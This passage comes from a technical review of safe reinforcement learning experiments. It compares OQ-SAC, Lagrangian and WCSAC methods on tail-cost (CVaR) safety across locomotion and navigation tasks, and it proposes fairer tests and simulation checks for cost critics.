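| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
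| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tails were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so none of these results was tail-safe. Only CPO stayed within the budget on average, so the other eight results mostly show algorithms failing to meet their own constraint.

The high averages may partly reflect how the policies were trained and tested. Ji and colleagues reported an average cost of about 23 for TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, about half the 47 in this table. Differences in training length or code could explain the gap. Testing with the mean action could also contribute, because a multiplier adjusted to the costs of randomly sampled actions may not suit a policy that always takes the mean action.

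### Stronger constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well:

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. One version maximizes reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and minimizes predicted violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state gives the actor the unspent fraction of the budget as an extra input. Once the robot has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward.
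- A tail-driven multiplier keeps an ordinary mean-cost critic but raises the weight on cost according to the tail of the last ten training episodes. At α = 0.1, that tail is the single worst episode.
- A quantile critic with 32 quantiles gives the actor a CVaR for each state and action, while the multiplier follows the CVaR of recent episodes.

As the weight on cost increased, return fell towards zero in all four families, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 16 constrained policies tested after training on PointGoal1 was tail-safe. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420 for the two families tested.

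Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards occupy places the robot needs to cross, so penalizing cost also discourages useful movement. This could explain the lost reward but not the remaining tail of high costs. A robot that stood still would also earn nothing, but it would have almost no cost unless it started in a hazard or a moving object hit it. Since Zhang and Weng propose standing still as a safe starting policy for navigation, the high costs at zero return suggest a training failure as well as a conflict between reward and safety.

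The quantile critic's training data may have contributed. A quarter of each training batch came from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost. This oversampling makes rare costs easier to learn, but it also makes the predicted distribution wrong. If the high-cost transitions were exactly those with a violation, violations would appear 3.25 times as often as in the stored data, and other transitions 0.75 times as often. For an action with a 2% chance of an immediate violation, the critic would learn a chance of 8%. Tetteh and Fleming describe no correction for this.

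### The optimistic quantile method

OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC, has three cost critics with 16 quantiles each. The actor's penalty is the average of the top four quantiles, so the actor trains on α = 0.25, a broader tail than in the test. While collecting data, the method shifts each action slightly, guided by optimistic estimates like ORAC's. It keeps the multiplier fixed at 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller.

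The table compares OQ-SAC with two standard algorithms. Each cell gives average return, average cost and CVaR at 0.1. Each result comes from three seeds, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which used five.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
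| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

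OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on at least one seed of every locomotion task, including the two where its average CVaR was below 25. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

The locomotion results provide little evidence about modelling the tail. At this budget, an average cost of 2.5 or less is enough to make a policy tail-safe, and OQ-SAC's averages across seeds were below 2.5 on all four tasks. The method made its policies safe by nearly eliminating violations, which an actor could also do with a large enough penalty on the mean cost.

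### Penalizing only the mean

In an ablation on HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming averaged all 16 quantiles in the actor's penalty instead of the top four, which makes it a penalty on the mean. They left the multiplier unchanged, so the penalty was generally smaller than in the full method. The policies were still tail-safe on every seed. On Hopper, they had an average return of 1,246 and a CVaR of 0.5, compared with 877 and 1.0 for the full method. The returns vary too much between seeds to show that the simpler penalty is better, but the CVaR penalty was not necessary for tail safety on these tasks.

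The optimistic exploration was not necessary either, since the CVaR penalty alone gave tail-safe policies on both tasks. Nobody tested a version with neither component. The mean-cost version still trained its critics by quantile regression, and Shahriari and colleagues found that training on a distribution can improve the predicted mean. The ablation therefore does not show that an ordinary critic would have done as well.

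With a single seed, lowering the training budget made SAC-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah at a budget of 10 and on Hopper at 5. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper at 5 but not on HalfCheetah at any budget tested. The tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policy earned a reward of only 1,693 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC, so a stricter limit on the mean can reduce reward substantially.

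### Limits of the evidence

Tetteh and Fleming observe that the tail was controllable only where policies often produced episodes that were both safe and high in reward. With OQ-SAC, 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within budget, compared with 7% on PointButton1. Their observation describes the outcome more than it explains it, since a policy that is safe in nearly all its episodes will usually have a safe tail.

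Another experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and a fixed multiplier of 0.06. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then to 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but CVaR was 116. The average cost of the six unsafe episodes must have been between 177 and 194. None of these policies was tail-safe, but a larger multiplier might have produced one that was, at least with a single hazard.

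The tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. The two groups differ in robots, rewards, sources of cost and randomness of layout, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters. The fixed multipliers add further uncertainty because researchers have to find a suitable one for each task by trial and error.

The number of seeds also affects the verdicts. OQ-SAC failed on one of five Walker2d seeds, and a random choice of three of those seeds would have had a 40% chance of missing the failure. Each CVaR estimate also depends on just ten episodes, so small differences between policies near the budget mean little.

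### Conflicting results for WCSAC

In tests by Tetteh and Fleming, the Gaussian version of WCSAC had a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah. Gao and colleagues report that WCSAC exceeded the same cost budget on the same task, which they attribute to its neglect of extreme costs. The choice of measure alone cannot explain the conflict, because a CVaR of 0 rules out a high average cost. But the experiments also differ in several other ways.

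| | Tetteh and Fleming | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost measured | After training | During training |
| Multiplier | Fixed at 5 | Learned, starting at 0.001 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 10 million |
| Seeds | 3 | 6 |

The multiplier is a plausible cause. The learned multiplier would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach the fixed value, and until it was large enough it would do little to slow the actor down. The actor algorithms may also differ. Gao and colleagues list a clip ratio among their WCSAC settings, which is a parameter of PPO and not of Soft Actor-Critic, on which the original method is based. Their networks had 64 units per layer, whereas Tetteh and Fleming used 256 for OQ-SAC.

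In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, the quantile version of WCSAC had an average cost of 0 on HalfCheetah over five seeds, which is a third piece of evidence that WCSAC can be safe on this task. Its average cost on Walker2d was 29.1, so a more flexible critic did not guarantee even a safe average cost.

The Gaussian version's failures in Tetteh and Fleming's tests are also hard to attribute to the shape of its distribution. On Hopper, its CVaR was 180, compared with 1.0 for OQ-SAC, but OQ-SAC also used optimistic exploration and a multiplier of 30, six times the Gaussian version's. On Ant, the Gaussian version was tail-safe, but its return was −683, so its safety was of little practical use.

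### A fair test of critic shape

A fair test would change only the way the actor's cost penalty describes the distribution. The reward critics, actor, network sizes, exploration, replay sampling and number of training steps would stay the same. One set of quantile critics could then provide three penalties:

1. The mean of all the quantiles.
2. The Gaussian CVaR formula, applied to the mean and standard deviation of the quantiles.
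3. The average of the highest quantiles, for the same α.

Comparing the second penalty with the third would isolate the effect of the Gaussian shape. Adding a separately trained Gaussian critic would show how much the way it learns the variance matters.

The penalties differ in size, so using the same multiplier for all of them would be unfair. The experimenter could instead train each version with a range of multipliers and compare returns at the same measured CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming tried seven multipliers for OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah and found several tail-safe policies with returns near 2,900, but they did not repeat the test for the Gaussian critic.

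The tasks must also produce costs whose average doesn't by itself determine tail safety. With a budget of 25, tail safety depends on the shape of the cost distribution only when the average cost is between 2.5 and 25. In the table comparing OQ-SAC with the two standard algorithms, five of the 24 average costs fall in that range.

More seeds would be needed too. Suppose two methods have three seeds each, and three of the six policies are tail-safe. If the methods are equally good, there is still a one in ten chance that all three safe policies come from the same method. With five seeds each and five safe policies, the chance is below 1%.

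### Checking the predicted tail by simulation

Even a fair comparison of policies would not show whether a critic's predictions are accurate. A simulator allows a direct check:

1. Freeze the actor and the critic, and save some states from the policy's own episodes. Include states with high predicted CVaR and states with low predicted CVaR.
2. Restore one saved state, take a chosen action, and then follow the policy. Add up the costs, using the critic's discount factor.
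3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random numbers, and compare the average of the 100 highest totals with the predicted CVaR at α = 0.1.
4. Repeat the test from the same state with a slightly different action, to see whether the simulated CVaR changes as the critic predicts.

The last step tests the slope of the predicted CVaR, which is what the actor learns from.

The simulation has to match what the critic learned to predict. If the training targets used actions sampled from the policy, the simulated runs must too. In the OQ-SAC experiments, the critic's targets did not stop at the 1,000-step time limit, so a run that starts at step 900 has to continue past step 1,000. At γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, everything after the first 500 simulated steps adds at most 0.66 to the discounted cost.

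Restoring the exact state can also hold fixed details that the critic never receives, such as the position of an obstacle outside the robot's sensor range. The critic's prediction should then cover many possible layouts, while the simulation covers only one. A second check avoids this problem by running the policy once from each of many independently sampled states and counting how often the total exceeds the predicted 0.9-quantile, which should happen in about 10% of runs. This check cannot replace the first, because overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others.

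Pooled episode costs cannot replace either check. Gao and colleagues found that a Gaussian fit pooled costs poorly, but a Gaussian critic like the one in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* models a separate distribution for each state and action. Pooled costs can have two peaks just because some starting layouts are harder than others, even if the distribution from each state is close to Gaussian.

A critic can also have a low training loss and still get the tail wrong, although *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* treats a low loss as evidence of an accurate critic. For the policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, a perfect critic has an average pinball loss of 4.5, because the outcomes are random. If the chance is 1%, a critic that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5, even though it misses every costly episode.

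Haußmann and Kandemir came closest to the direct check when they compared reward critics with simulated runs, but they aligned the means first. A test of a cost critic should not align them, because an error in the mean can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the budget.
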